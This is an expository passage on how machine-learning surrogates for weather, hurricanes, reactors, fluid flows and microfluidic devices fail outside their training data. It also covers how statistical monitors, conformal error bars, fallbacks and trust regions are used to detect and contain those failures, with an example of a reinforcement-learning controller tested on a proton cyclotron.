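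In mountainous areas in summer, AIFS predicted slightly more of the hot extremes than IFS but raised many more false alarms, because its forecasts were too warm. This does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose AI models were too cool. Gascón's hot extremes are the hottest 1% of days at each station, and the training data contain many such days, so the comparison is weak evidence of how AIFS would forecast record-breaking heat. Gascón also compared forecasts with thermometer readings, while Zhang and colleagues compared most of theirs with ERA5, which can itself be wrong in a narrow valley.

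An AI model can also produce impossible values. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) gives negative rainfall as an example. Negative rainfall is obviously an error, unlike the plausible Category 3 storm that the noTC networks forecast in place of Lee.

### A hurricane season with AI guidance

In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI models in its real-time forecasting for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with those of many models, including one from Google DeepMind. The table gives the average error in a storm's forecast position, in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 km). GFS is the main physical weather model of the US National Weather Service.

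| Ocean and time ahead | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 159.1 |

DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than any other individual model in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, it was about as good as the official forecast at predicting wind speed beyond the first day. In the eastern Pacific, the official wind forecasts were better at every lead time, and physical models built for hurricanes predicted wind speed better than DeepMind's model from about two and a half days ahead.

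NHC's rules make this a more realistic test than most. NHC includes a model only if its forecasts were available at least two-thirds of the time. If a model's latest run finishes too late for the forecasters, NHC uses the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position. Some AI models were not reliably available on time, so the table shows how one successful model performed, not how AI models perform in general. Forecasters could also consult the AI models while preparing the official forecasts, so the two are not independent.

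The season's sample was also small. The five-day errors in the Atlantic come from 59 forecasts, many made six hours apart for the same storm. The first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific are missing because DeepMind's model was not yet available. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors in the 2026 season up to 6 September, smaller than NHC's own. These figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at NHC, and are not an official verification.

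Three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5 in 2025, including Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October. NOAA, NHC's parent agency, rates DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa as comparable to the official ones or slightly better. But this doesn't show that the model can extrapolate. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), DeepMind trained it on global weather data and records of tropical cyclones from the past 45 years, and those records include many Category 5 storms. Finding out how the model would perform without them would require retraining it on data that excludes them, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet. Daily use can't test whether the model extrapolates until a storm stronger than any in the records occurs.

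### Correcting weak storms and supplying missing ones

AIFS places cyclones better than IFS but makes them too weak, although its training data include strong ones. One cause is training on squared error, which favours averaged forecasts, and another is the coarse grid, which cannot represent a storm's small inner core. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* found that storms were already markedly too weak 12 hours into the forecast in a version that had only the first stage of training, so errors that build up over a long rollout cannot be the main cause. The Full networks of Sun and colleagues also made storms somewhat too weak, but their experiment could still isolate the effect of leaving storms out of the training data because the noTC networks had the same grid and training method.

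In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) leave AIFS unchanged and train a second model to predict its error. The second model's inputs are the storm's forecast track and strength, and the wind, temperature and humidity that AIFS predicts around it. The researchers trained this model on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025.

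- Without the correction, AIFS's wind speeds were on average almost 29 knots (54 km/h) too low. With it, they were about 2 knots too low.
- For storms that strengthened rapidly, the typical error fell from around 70 to about 23 knots.
- Over all storms, the corrected error was around 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's cyclone model.

The corrected forecasts still underestimate the peak of some rapidly strengthening storms, and the system was not yet running in real time in August 2026. The method also needs past storms to learn the error from, so it can correct a known weakness on the kinds of storm already in the archive, but there is no evidence yet that it would work for stronger storms. Giving rare storms more weight in training has the same limitation, and Sun and colleagues say it cannot help if the training data contain no such storms.

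Sun and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, favour using physical models to create examples of events missing from the archive. An ordinary simulation would take a very long time to produce an exceptional storm. In rare-event sampling, a program runs many simulations, stops those that stay ordinary and makes slightly altered copies of those heading towards an extreme. A fast AI model could help identify which simulations are likely to produce one. Developers would then add the resulting storms to the training data.

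Zhang and colleagues see promise in training on simulated storms because FourCastNet forecasts tropical cyclones much better when its training data include strong ones. However, Sun and colleagues, who ran that experiment, took the strong cyclones from ERA5 rather than from simulations. A network trained on simulated storms might learn the errors of the physical model that made them, and Sun and colleagues warn that nobody has worked out how to insert an artificial storm into a realistic global map without causing unphysical forecasts. Generative AI could produce storms with less computation, but it has not been shown to create realistic extremes beyond its own training data.

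The problem could also affect estimates of how often very rare storms occur. Some researchers want to make these estimates by using AI models to generate thousands of years of artificial weather and counting the storms. If the model cannot produce storms stronger than those in a few decades of training data, a longer run will not make the count more reliable. Sun and colleagues present this as a concern that still needs investigation. They suggest training an AI model on a short part of a long simulation from a physical climate model, letting it generate a long run, and comparing its extremes with those in the rest of the simulation.

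## How well monitors detect inputs a model cannot handle

The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast Hurricane Lee as a plausible moderate storm, and nothing in their output showed that the forecast was unreliable. Engineers add monitors to flag such predictions. A monitor computes a number for each prediction and flags the prediction if the number crosses a threshold. It can miss a bad prediction or flag a good one, and changing the threshold to make one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common.

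Many studies test only whether a monitor can tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but users need to know which predictions are wrong. The surgical robots described earlier were easier to predict just outside the training range than inside it, so a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar design would have rejected good predictions.

### Distance from the training data

One simple monitor measures how far a new input lies from the nearest training example. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, describe a version from Idaho National Laboratory and North Carolina State University called LADDR. For a single input at distance d from the nearest example, its reliability score amounts to

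R = 0.2^(d/r),

where r is the distance at which the user wants the score to have fallen to 20%. If the monitor rejects scores below 0.5, it accepts inputs up to 0.43r away. For the spring, with data up to 0.05 m and r = 0.01 m, it would accept compressions up to about 0.054 m. With several inputs, each gets its own r.

The researchers tested LADDR on simulated accidents in a sodium-cooled reactor with two main pumps, one of which slows down. A network uses the coolant flow and the coolant temperature above the core to predict the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which operators generally cannot measure. LADDR compares both inputs and the prediction with the training data, so it can also flag a prediction that doesn't fit a familiar input. The network's training data came from accidents in which the failing pump kept at least 52% of its speed. In the more severe accidents, the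 pump fell to 39% or less. A prediction counts as good if it is within 10 °C of the simulated temperature.

| | Accidents like those in training | More severe accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Good predictions rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Bad predictions accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Bad predictions rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |

LADDR missed 13% of the network's bad predictions for familiar accidents and 10% for severe ones. But it rejected half of all predictions for the severe accidents, and more than half of the rejected predictions were good. The network was wrong about equally often in both groups (24% and 27%), so the severe accidents were unfamiliar but not much harder to predict.

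Chen and colleagues deliberately made the network inaccurate so that there would be errors for LADDR to detect, so these rates may not hold for a well-trained network. They also tested only three variables. In data with hundreds of variables, the distances between points tend to become nearly equal, which makes near points harder to distinguish from far ones.

A distance monitor can detect only differences in the numbers it compares, so one that compares only positions would miss the spring's rubber stop, just as the range check did.

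### Disagreement and predicted uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so a developer can use the spread between them as a monitor. The spread does not reveal errors that all the networks share. For example, suppose several engineers fit straight lines to their own measurements of the spring and get slopes that differ by about 1%. At 0.2 m their predictions differ by about 0.2 N, but all of them are about 77 N too low.

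A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, and its uncertainty grows with distance. For a common version with one noise-free training example at distance d, the variance is

s²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)),

where s² is the largest possible variance and ℓ is a length that the developer sets or fits. At half of ℓ the variance has reached 22% of its maximum, and at twice ℓ it has reached 98%. If ℓ is too short, nearly every new input gets the maximum, and if it is too long, hardly any does. Once s and ℓ are fixed, the variance depends only on where the inputs lie, so it has the same blind spot as a distance monitor.

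In evidential deep learning, a single network predicts both a value and how much evidence supports it. One of its outputs acts like a count of observations, and a higher count means a smaller predicted uncertainty. This is fast, but the network learned to produce the count from its training data, so the count can be wrong for inputs unlike that data.

In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) compared these three methods with Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace method on a flow surrogate. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the prediction changes. The Laplace method estimates how far the fitted weights could move without making the fit much worse. The surrogate consists of an autoencoder that compresses the flow field and a second network that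 predicts the next compressed state. They trained it on flow past a cylinder, which sheds a regular trail of vortices.

The three unfamiliar datasets were distant regions of the same flow, the steady flow between two sliding plates (Couette flow), and random numbers. The table gives the probability that the uncertainty, computed using only the autoencoder, is higher for a random unfamiliar sample than for a random familiar one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

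| Method | Distant regions | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of six | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evidential | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Laplace | 0.49 | below 0.05 | 0.68 |

The Laplace method assigned higher confidence to almost every Couette sample than to the familiar flow, so reversing its flags would have made them more accurate.

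The ranking changed when both parts of the surrogate were connected. The Gaussian process still scored 1.00 on all three datasets and the evidential method rose to between 0.96 and 1.00, while the ensemble fell to 0.54, 0.57 and 0.72. The ensemble's drop is weak evidence about ensembles in general. Ebert and colleagues had trained all the second networks on the output of one autoencoder and then paired them with other autoencoders, and they suspect that this mismatch caused the drop.

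The Gaussian process also had an advantage because the researchers chose its settings by how well they separated the familiar data from these same unfamiliar datasets. Its perfect scores therefore don't show how well it would detect a shift that wasn't used to choose its settings. And because the scores measure detection of unfamiliar inputs instead of prediction errors, a monitor with a high score can still raise false alarms. The Gaussian process rated Couette flow, which is very simple, as less familiar than random numbers, and Ebert and colleagues warn that the method may flag flows the surrogate predicts well.

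### An extra output that must match the others

Computers have long added check digits to messages so that the receiver can detect transmission errors. Lauer, Blake and Freund (2024), in *Soft Checksums to Flag Untrustworthy Machine Learning Surrogate Predictions*, apply this idea to a surrogate for atomic physics in fusion simulations. The surrogate takes 87 numbers and predicts how strongly a plasma absorbs radiation at 85 frequencies. The researchers added an 86th output and trained it to equal a fixed function of the other 85, such as their sum. On a new input, the program calculates the function from the 85 predictions, compares the result with the 86th output, and flags the prediction if the difference is large.

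The threshold was set so that 1% of familiar inputs raised a flag. The unfamiliar inputs came from real simulations on the far side of a line drawn through the range of densities and temperatures. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that raised no flag.

| Training of the check output | Sum | Sine of the scaled sum |
|---|---|---|
| Match the function of the true outputs | 8.9% | 3.8% |
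| Also reward mismatches on random inputs outside the training range | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Also penalise mismatches with the predicted outputs on training data | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Both additions | 13.6% | 7.3% |

Using the sum has a mathematical drawback. If a network's last layer is linear and fits the data by exact least squares, the best weights for the sum are the sums of the weights for the 85 outputs. The check then holds for every input, however strange, and never raises a flag. Real training is not exact, so some mismatch remains to detect. The same mathematics may also help explain why penalising mismatches made the monitor worse, although Lauer and colleagues suggest another cause, that the penalty and the original training target pull the check output towards different values.

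The mismatch also rose with the prediction error on unfamiliar inputs, so it may help estimate how wrong a prediction is. However, the researchers tuned the method on the same unfamiliar data they tested it on, and they did not compare it with other monitors. The random inputs used in training all lay outside the overall range of the data, so they cannot train the monitor to detect inputs that fall in gaps within that range.

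A monitor that misses only 1.6% of unfamiliar inputs can still raise mostly false alarms when such inputs are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it flags about 98 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 familiar inputs, so only about 9% of the inputs it flags are unfamiliar.

### What is left over in the equations

When the equations are known, a program can put the prediction into them and see how far they are from balancing. The remainder is called the residual, and computing it requires no correct answer. For steady heat flow through a uniform wall, the temperature at each evenly spaced point should be the average of its two neighbours, so the residual at point i is

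T(i−1) − 2T(i) + T(i+1).

Suppose the true temperatures are 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 °C. A prediction of 20, 16, 10, 5 and 0 leaves residuals of −2, 1 and 0 at the three inner points, which reveals the error. But a prediction of 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 leaves no residual, although it is 5 degrees too warm everywhere. Catching this error would require a separate check of the temperatures at the wall's surfaces.

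Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, tested residuals as a monitor for surrogates that predict airflow around wing sections. They ranked the predictions by residual and by true error, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.61 for Transolver, a strong network, about 0.40 for a much weaker one, and 0.85 for a graph network. The 0.85 makes the monitor look better than it is, because the graph network's errors varied widely and were easier to rank.

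If a user can reject one prediction in ten, rejecting the tenth with the largest errors reduces error the most. Rejecting by residual achieved about 67% of that reduction, and combining the residual with ensemble disagreement achieved about 91%.

The residual also tracked error outside the training range. The monitor scored 0.87 to 0.91 at picking out the worst tenth of predictions on the wing data, on the same scale as in the flow comparison. Scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 when out-of-distribution tests on a second dataset were included. The residual may track error on unfamiliar inputs because it depends only on the prediction and the equations, so the input doesn't have to resemble the training data.

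Jabbary and Ghanavati found that in one unfamiliar regime, the signal from the weaker network collapsed unless they first applied a learned correction. Their error bars kept roughly the intended coverage in the out-of-distribution tests, but they do not guarantee the same coverage elsewhere. Even the reference solution has a residual, because it does not exactly satisfy the monitor's discretised equations, and some errors, like the uniform 5 degrees in the wall, leave no residual. They therefore use residuals to rank predictions, not to estimate the size of an error. The method is also better at finding bad cases than at finding the bad region within a case, where the correlation was only about 0.32 even after averaging over patches.

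A small residual is also not a good target for repairs. With more rounds of a learned correction, the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.62 while one measure of the error fell from 3.92 to 2.29.

A residual check tests only whether a prediction satisfies the chosen equations. If those equations describe an intact pipe, the check would accept the wrong prediction for the leaking pipe described earlier and flag the true flow.

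### Conformal prediction and its condition

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set error bars for any model. The user sets aside calibration cases not used in training and ranks the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the error bar is the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*). With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the user takes the 90th smallest error.

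If the new case is no different in kind from the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90%.

For the spring, 99 evenly spaced compressions from 0.0005 to 0.0495 m stand in for random ones. The straight line's 90th smallest error is 0.236 N, which occurs at 0.045 m. The engineer therefore reports each prediction plus or minus 0.236 N, an interval that contains the true force for 90% of compressions spread evenly over the range.

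The 90% figure is an average. The interval covers every case up to 0.045 m and none from there to 0.05 m. If a new user compresses the spring only between 0.045 and 0.05 m, coverage drops from 90% to zero even though every input is still within the recorded range. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the cases in use to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics.

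Gopakumar and colleagues claim guaranteed error bars "even on out-of-training-distribution scenarios". This is possible because the guarantee requires the calibration data, not the training data, to match the inputs being predicted. If a surrogate was trained on one kind of wave and the user wants to predict another, the user can run the solver on some examples of the new kind and calibrate on those. The error bars will then have the right coverage, though they may be very wide. But the user first has to know about the change and obtain correct answers under the new conditions, so the method doesn't protect against a change nobody has noticed.

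The coverage in Gopakumar and colleagues also applies to each point of a field separately, so a forecast with 20 million values and 95% coverage at every point will on average have a million values outside their error bars.

### A test on microfluidic devices

Microfluidic devices push fluids through very narrow channels to make droplets of a chosen size. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, October 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests how well surrogates for these devices cope with new laboratories, fluids and designs. It uses six public tables of measurements and no new experiments. This is the hardest test discussed here because real users make these changes and much of the relevant physics is missing from the tables.

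Zhang first rebuilt a published model that predicts droplet diameter from eight inputs, such as the width of the opening and the ratio of the flow rates. On random held-out rows from the model's 868-row table, the average error was 5.27%. On 64 rows from four other publications, the error roughly doubled, to 10.97% when averaged over 15 models each trained on 80% of the table, and to 11.26% for a single model trained on the whole table.

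Conformal intervals with a target of 90% covered 91.0% of the held-out rows but only 55.1% of the outside rows. The intervals widened from an average of 29 to 37 micrometres (µm), but not enough. In a later analysis, calibrating on whole device designs that the model had not seen raised coverage on outside data to 85%. Those intervals were 90 µm wide, more than the 86 µm median diameter of the single droplets in the table.

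A distance monitor seemed to work well overall, but not when the results were broken down by publication. Zhang flagged outside rows that were farther from their five nearest training examples than 95% of the training rows were. Of the 26 rows that passed, 24 had errors below 10 µm, compared with 38 of all 64 outside rows.

| Source of the rows | Rows | Rows that passed | Average relative error | Average error (µm) |
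|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galogahi | 24 | 0 | 8.4% | 11.0 |
| Lashkaripour | 20 | 20 | 8.8% | 3.8 |
| Mazutis | 6 | 6 | 19.4% | 8.5 |
| Roumpea | 14 | 0 | 16.3% | 28.1 |

The monitor either accepted or rejected all the rows from a given publication. It rejected every row from the publication with the smallest percentage error and accepted every row from the one with the largest. Zhang also tried other statistics computed from the inputs, but none ranked the outside rows by relative error as well as channel size alone.

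Two further tests were stricter, because Zhang fixed the model and the criteria for success before looking at the answers. The first left out all 87 rows for one surfactant, a soap-like additive called Triton X-100. The error was 19.8%, about two and a half times the average of 7.85% when Zhang left out each of the other chemical groups in turn. The 90% intervals contained the true value for only 44.8% of the rows. A range check passed all 87 rows, because every input was within the training range. The best of the other monitors removed about a tenth of the rows and reduced the average error only from 19.8% to 18.6%, which could be chance given how many monitors were tried. The table doesn't record how quickly the surfactant reaches a droplet's surface, which plausibly affects the droplet's size, so this is probably a case of a hidden variable.

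In the second strict test, a model learned the size of liposomes (tiny fatty capsules that can carry drugs) from one laboratory's data and predicted the sizes of liposomes made in another. Its average error was 240%, and 22 of its 57 predictions were negative diameters. A range check flagged 39 of the 57 rows, so this change did show up in the inputs. But the 18 rows that passed had a median error of 88%. After seeing the answers, Zhang refitted the model to the logarithm of the size, which rules out negative values. The error fell to 43%, still about two and a half times the new model's error within the first laboratory. The second laboratory also used a different liquid from the one used in almost all of the training rows, so the test cannot separate the effect of the liquid from that of the equipment.

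When only the mix of inputs has changed, conformal intervals can be corrected by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. On the data from other publications, this correction made every interval infinitely wide. Such intervals always contain the true value, but they have no practical use except as a warning that the calibration data contain nothing comparable.

A classifier trained to tell test inputs from training inputs was a partial exception to the poor results. For new device shapes, it helped rank individual cases in 12 of 30 splits. However, it needs a whole batch of new inputs at once, so it cannot judge each one as it arrives. Zhang concludes that no statistic computed from inputs alone can certify individual predictions, but the data support this only for the monitors and tables tried. The outside set also covers only four publications.

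### Why the results differ

How well a monitor detects a change depends largely on whether the change shows in the input. Random numbers and Couette flow look nothing like the trail of vortices behind a cylinder, so a monitor that compares inputs can easily tell them apart. In the microfluidics study, the distance monitor also rejected every row after a large change, from single droplets to droplets inside other droplets. With Triton X-100, the recorded inputs looked ordinary, so such a monitor had nothing to detect.

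Measured outcomes can reveal model errors that the inputs alone do not. Zhang left out 106 groups of rows, one group at a time. For two measurements from each group, Zhang divided the original model's average error by the spread of the two errors. This ratio had a correlation of 0.80 with how much the model would gain from retraining with those two measurements. Two statistics that used no outcomes had correlations of −0.07 and −0.03 with that gain.

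The kind of shift also affects how reliable error bars are. Zhang also tested a Gaussian process on the change of device type. When it was trained on single droplets and tested on double ones, its 90% intervals covered 96% of cases, with an average width of 49 µm for droplets with a median diameter of 35 µm. When it was trained on double droplets and tested on single ones, they covered 65%. For a table of drug-carrying nanoparticles that combined results from many publications, conformal intervals covered at least 94% of cases with new ingredients, publications and preparation methods. The data for fitting and calibration already included 33 publications, so a new one was not a large shift. However, the typical error was about 41% even before the shift.

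Access to equations explains much of the contrast with NeuroForge. A surrogate for airflow predicts velocity and pressure at every point, which is enough to compute a residual. The microfluidic tables contain a single diameter per row and no flow field. The only law that applies directly is conservation of volume: if a device injects Q cubic micrometres of fluid per second as droplets of diameter d, it must produce

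F = 6Q/(πd³)

droplets per second. The Triton X-100 predictions were on average 19% too large. A diameter 19% too large implies a droplet rate 41% too low, so counting droplets for a few seconds would expose the error. The recorded inputs alone cannot, because any predicted diameter has some rate that satisfies the equation.

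## How a system is kept within safe limits

A monitor can only flag a problem, so before a model goes into use, people have to decide which inputs it may receive, what takes over after a flag, and who may change these rules. None of the monitors gave a useful warning of the model's errors on the droplets made with Triton X-100. A simple rule against using the model with any surfactant missing from its training data would have prevented them.

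### Six steps and who takes them

| Step | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the permitted inputs and uses | The people responsible for the equipment or the result, advised by the developer | The declaration omits a condition that nobody thought of |
| Bound the outputs | Engineers who know the physics and the hardware | A wrong value lies within the bounds |
| Run a monitor | The developer chooses the check, and whoever bears the cost of an error sets the threshold | A bad prediction raises no flag |
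| Hand over to a fallback | The operators | The fallback is too slow or no longer works |
| Log the case | The operators and their auditors | The log covers only flagged cases |
| Requalify the model after a change | Someone other than the developer | The physical system changes while the software stays the same, so nobody requalifies anything |

Developers should set a model's acceptance criteria before testing it, because otherwise they can choose criteria that the model happens to meet. The US National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a report on large pretrained models for the Department of Energy, recommends acceptance criteria "declared in advance" for a specific task and operating regime. The criteria should include figures for accuracy, stability and response time.

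A declaration can restrict uses as well as inputs. *Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, by Britton, Cappello and colleagues, describes a Department of Energy project on power grids in which a surrogate only screens and ranks failure scenarios. A physics-based model then recalculates every selected scenario, so the surrogate's errors do not enter the final risk figures. But if the surrogate ranks a dangerous scenario as harmless, that scenario never reaches the physics-based model. Britton and colleagues released the text as a draft in May 2026, and they warn that generative AI wrote the first version of large parts of it and that they are still checking it. The text is therefore better evidence of what such projects intend than of how well their safeguards work.

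A program can enforce an output bound by clipping values that fall outside it or by rejecting them. When the liposome model predicted negative diameters, clipping them to the smallest size in the training data would have turned an obvious failure into a plausible number. Rejecting the predictions keeps the failure visible. Clipping makes more sense for commands to a machine, because the machine needs some command and the hardware can at least tolerate the end of its permitted range. Neither method catches a wrong value inside the bounds. For example, the straight line predicted 23 N at 0.2 m for a spring whose true force there is 100 N, and that prediction would pass any sensible bound.

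The right fallback depends on how soon the system needs an answer. A design study can wait for the solver, but a machine in motion needs something immediate, such as a simple conventional controller or the last accepted value. Reusing the last accepted value, which engineers call "hold last good", is safe only while the system changes slowly. If a temperature rises by 2 degrees a second, the held value is 120 degrees too low after a minute. Britton and colleagues advise running a fallback program periodically, because one that nobody has run for two years may no longer fit the rest of the workflow. A human fallback can also fail, because experts who receive too many requests start to approve them mechanically.

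The National Academies recommend logging the timing, inputs, intermediate states and actions. Even a complete log does not show how many bad predictions the monitor missed. To estimate that number, the operators have to run the solver on a random sample of the predictions the system accepted.

The same report recommends requalification after any change to the data, the model, the controller or the operating range. The model first runs with a detailed simulator, then on the control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", in which it receives live data but nobody acts on its output. This is slow, but even a small change can do great damage. Fine-tuning, for example, badly reduced the blood-flow model's accuracy on its original task. If a model fails under some conditions, the National Academies suggest confining it to conditions where the evidence is sufficient, or using it only for advice until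 it passes.

### What a fallback costs

Suppose a surrogate takes 1 second and the solver takes 1,000. The program always runs the surrogate first and calls the solver for a share p of the inputs. The average time per call is then

1 + 1,000p seconds.

| Share of calls that fall back | Average time | Speed-up over the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 s | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 s | 500 |
| 1% | 11 s | 91 |
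| 5% | 51 s | 20 |
| 10% | 101 s | 10 |
| 50% | 501 s | 2 |

If a fraction p of calls fall back to the solver, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/p. Suppose the solver takes 1,000 seconds and the surrogate takes 1 second. If 5% of calls fall back, the average call takes 51 seconds, which is about 20 times as fast as the solver alone. A surrogate that took a tenth of a second would reduce the average only to 50.1 seconds, so at this point the developer gains much more by reducing the number of fallbacks.

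The safety gained depends on how many bad predictions the monitor catches. If 5% of inputs lead to bad predictions and the monitor catches 90% of them, it correctly sends 4.5% of all calls to the solver. The system accepts a bad prediction in the remaining 0.5% of calls, or 5,000 times in a million. To keep the total fallback rate at 5%, the monitor can raise a false alarm on only about one in 190 good predictions.

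Few of the monitors described earlier come close to this. The reactor monitor LADDR rejected about 6% of the good predictions for familiar accidents. At that rate, about 10.5% of calls in the example would fall back, and the speed-up would be about nine. For the severe accidents, LADDR rejected half of all predictions, which would reduce the speed-up to two.

A stricter monitor accepts fewer errors but makes the system slower. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99% of bad predictions but also flags 20% of good ones. The share of bad accepted answers falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, while the fallback rate rises to 24% and the speed-up drops to about fourfold. Spot checks add less time. Running the solver on a random 1% of the accepted cases adds about 10 seconds to the average call. In 100,000 calls, it would expose about five of the 500 bad answers, enough to estimate the total roughly.

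An average also doesn't show when the fallbacks happen. Flags tend to come in clusters, as when the microfluidics monitor rejected every row from some publications and none from others. If a user moves to new conditions and the monitor flags 1,000 calls in a row, a single solver needs more than 11 days to work through them. A controller that must act every few seconds cannot wait for even one solver run. For such systems, the National Academies recommend a guaranteed maximum computing time, with a conservative controller that takes over when the model exceeds it.

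### Why an optimiser finds a surrogate's errors

The share of bad inputs, treated as fixed so far, rises when an optimisation program chooses the inputs, as the earlier robot-planning tests suggested. Suppose a surrogate predicts the quality of 1,000 equally good designs, with random errors that have a typical size of 1 unit. Because the designs are equally good, a program that picks the highest prediction also picks the largest overestimate, which averages 3.2 units. With a million designs, it averages 4.9 units.

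The effect is worse if the errors grow outside the training data. Say the engineer wants to compress the spring as far as possible without exceeding 20 N. The correct answer is 0.1 m, but the straight line predicts 20 N at 0.174 m, where the true force is 70 N. The line underestimates the force everywhere beyond its data, so a search for the largest permitted compression leads into the region where the line's error is largest.

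A trust region limits how far each search step may go from the last point that the solver or a measurement has confirmed. The engineer could start at 0.05 m, allow steps of at most 0.02 m, and measure the force after each one. After the first step, the engineer would predict each new force from a straight line through the last two readings.

| Step to | Predicted force | Measured force |
|---|---|---|
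| 0.07 m | 8.1 N | 10.4 N |
| 0.09 m | 14.6 N | 16.3 N |
| 0.103 m | 20.0 N | 21.1 N |

After three measurements, the search has overshot the limit by 1.1 N instead of 50 N. A typical trust-region program also adjusts the step size by comparing the predicted change with the real one. It shortens the next step if they differ a lot and lengthens it if they agree.

A trust region makes errors smaller but does not prevent them. If something broke at 20 N, the last step would break it, so the engineer would have to aim for a lower force. A hidden rubber stop like the one described earlier could add as much as 40 N in a single 0.02 m step. The method also searches only near the current design, so it may end at a mediocre design when a much better one is further away.

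Britton and colleagues recommend similar precautions for surrogates in design searches. They advise against long searches that rely on the surrogate alone, and suggest using the solver or an experiment to check uncertain and unusual candidates as well as promising ones. Checking only the promising ones would reveal designs that the surrogate overrates but miss those it underrates.

### A learned controller on a proton accelerator

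Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025), in *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*, tested a learned controller on a powerful cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The cyclotron, Injector 2, accelerates protons as they spiral outward through a magnetic field. It needs continual retuning because of temperature changes and other slow drifts, and operators normally do this by hand. Most of the researchers work for Transmutex, a company that wants to drive nuclear reactors with such accelerators, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

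The controller, or agent, is a neural network that learns by trial and error. Every 10 seconds it reads 14 measurements, including the timing of the proton bunches and the beam losses, and sets 14 controls: the main magnet current, one accelerating voltage and 12 small correction coils. It receives a higher score when the timing is right, losses are low and the correction coils carry little current.

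The team limited the agent in several ways.

- They trained it with a beam of 20 microamperes (µA), 1% of the nominal current, so that a mistake could do little damage.
- They scanned the two most powerful controls by hand in advance and set bounds that left a margin before the machine's protection would act.
- Their software triggered an interlock (an automatic intervention) if a timing signal became invalid, losses passed a threshold, or the extracted current deviated by more than 20% from its nominal value.
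- After a first interlock, the agent went back to its last valid settings with a small random change. If that failed, the software took control away from the agent until the beam had been stable for at least 40 seconds.
- The software logged the time, type and cause of every interlock.

The facility's own protection systems also stayed active. Haj Tahar and colleagues tried five configurations, which differ in how many turns the protons make before leaving the machine. In the table, training counts as complete once the agent solved every later tuning task within ten steps.

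| Turns | Accelerating resonators in use | Agent at the start | Training time | Interlocks (after training was complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | Untrained | 4.0 h | 21 (3) |
| 73 | 3 | Pretrained on a surrogate | 2.3 h | 12 (0) |
| 74 | 3 | Taken over from 73 turns | 5.8 h | 51 (3) |
| 89 | 2 | Untrained | 0.9 h | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | Untrained | 2.1 h | 4 (1) |

Even with the bounds, the agent caused 88 interlocks, most of them while it was still exploring. Operators had changed from one configuration to the next in 9 to 47 minutes, with at most seven interlocks per change. Because operators have years of experience, Haj Tahar and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, and they see the agent's benefit in what it can do afterwards. In overnight runs in three of the configurations, it corrected drifts and deliberate disturbances without triggering an interlock. In one of these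 runs, at 74 turns, beam losses rose slowly during the night, and half an hour of retraining the next day reduced them again.

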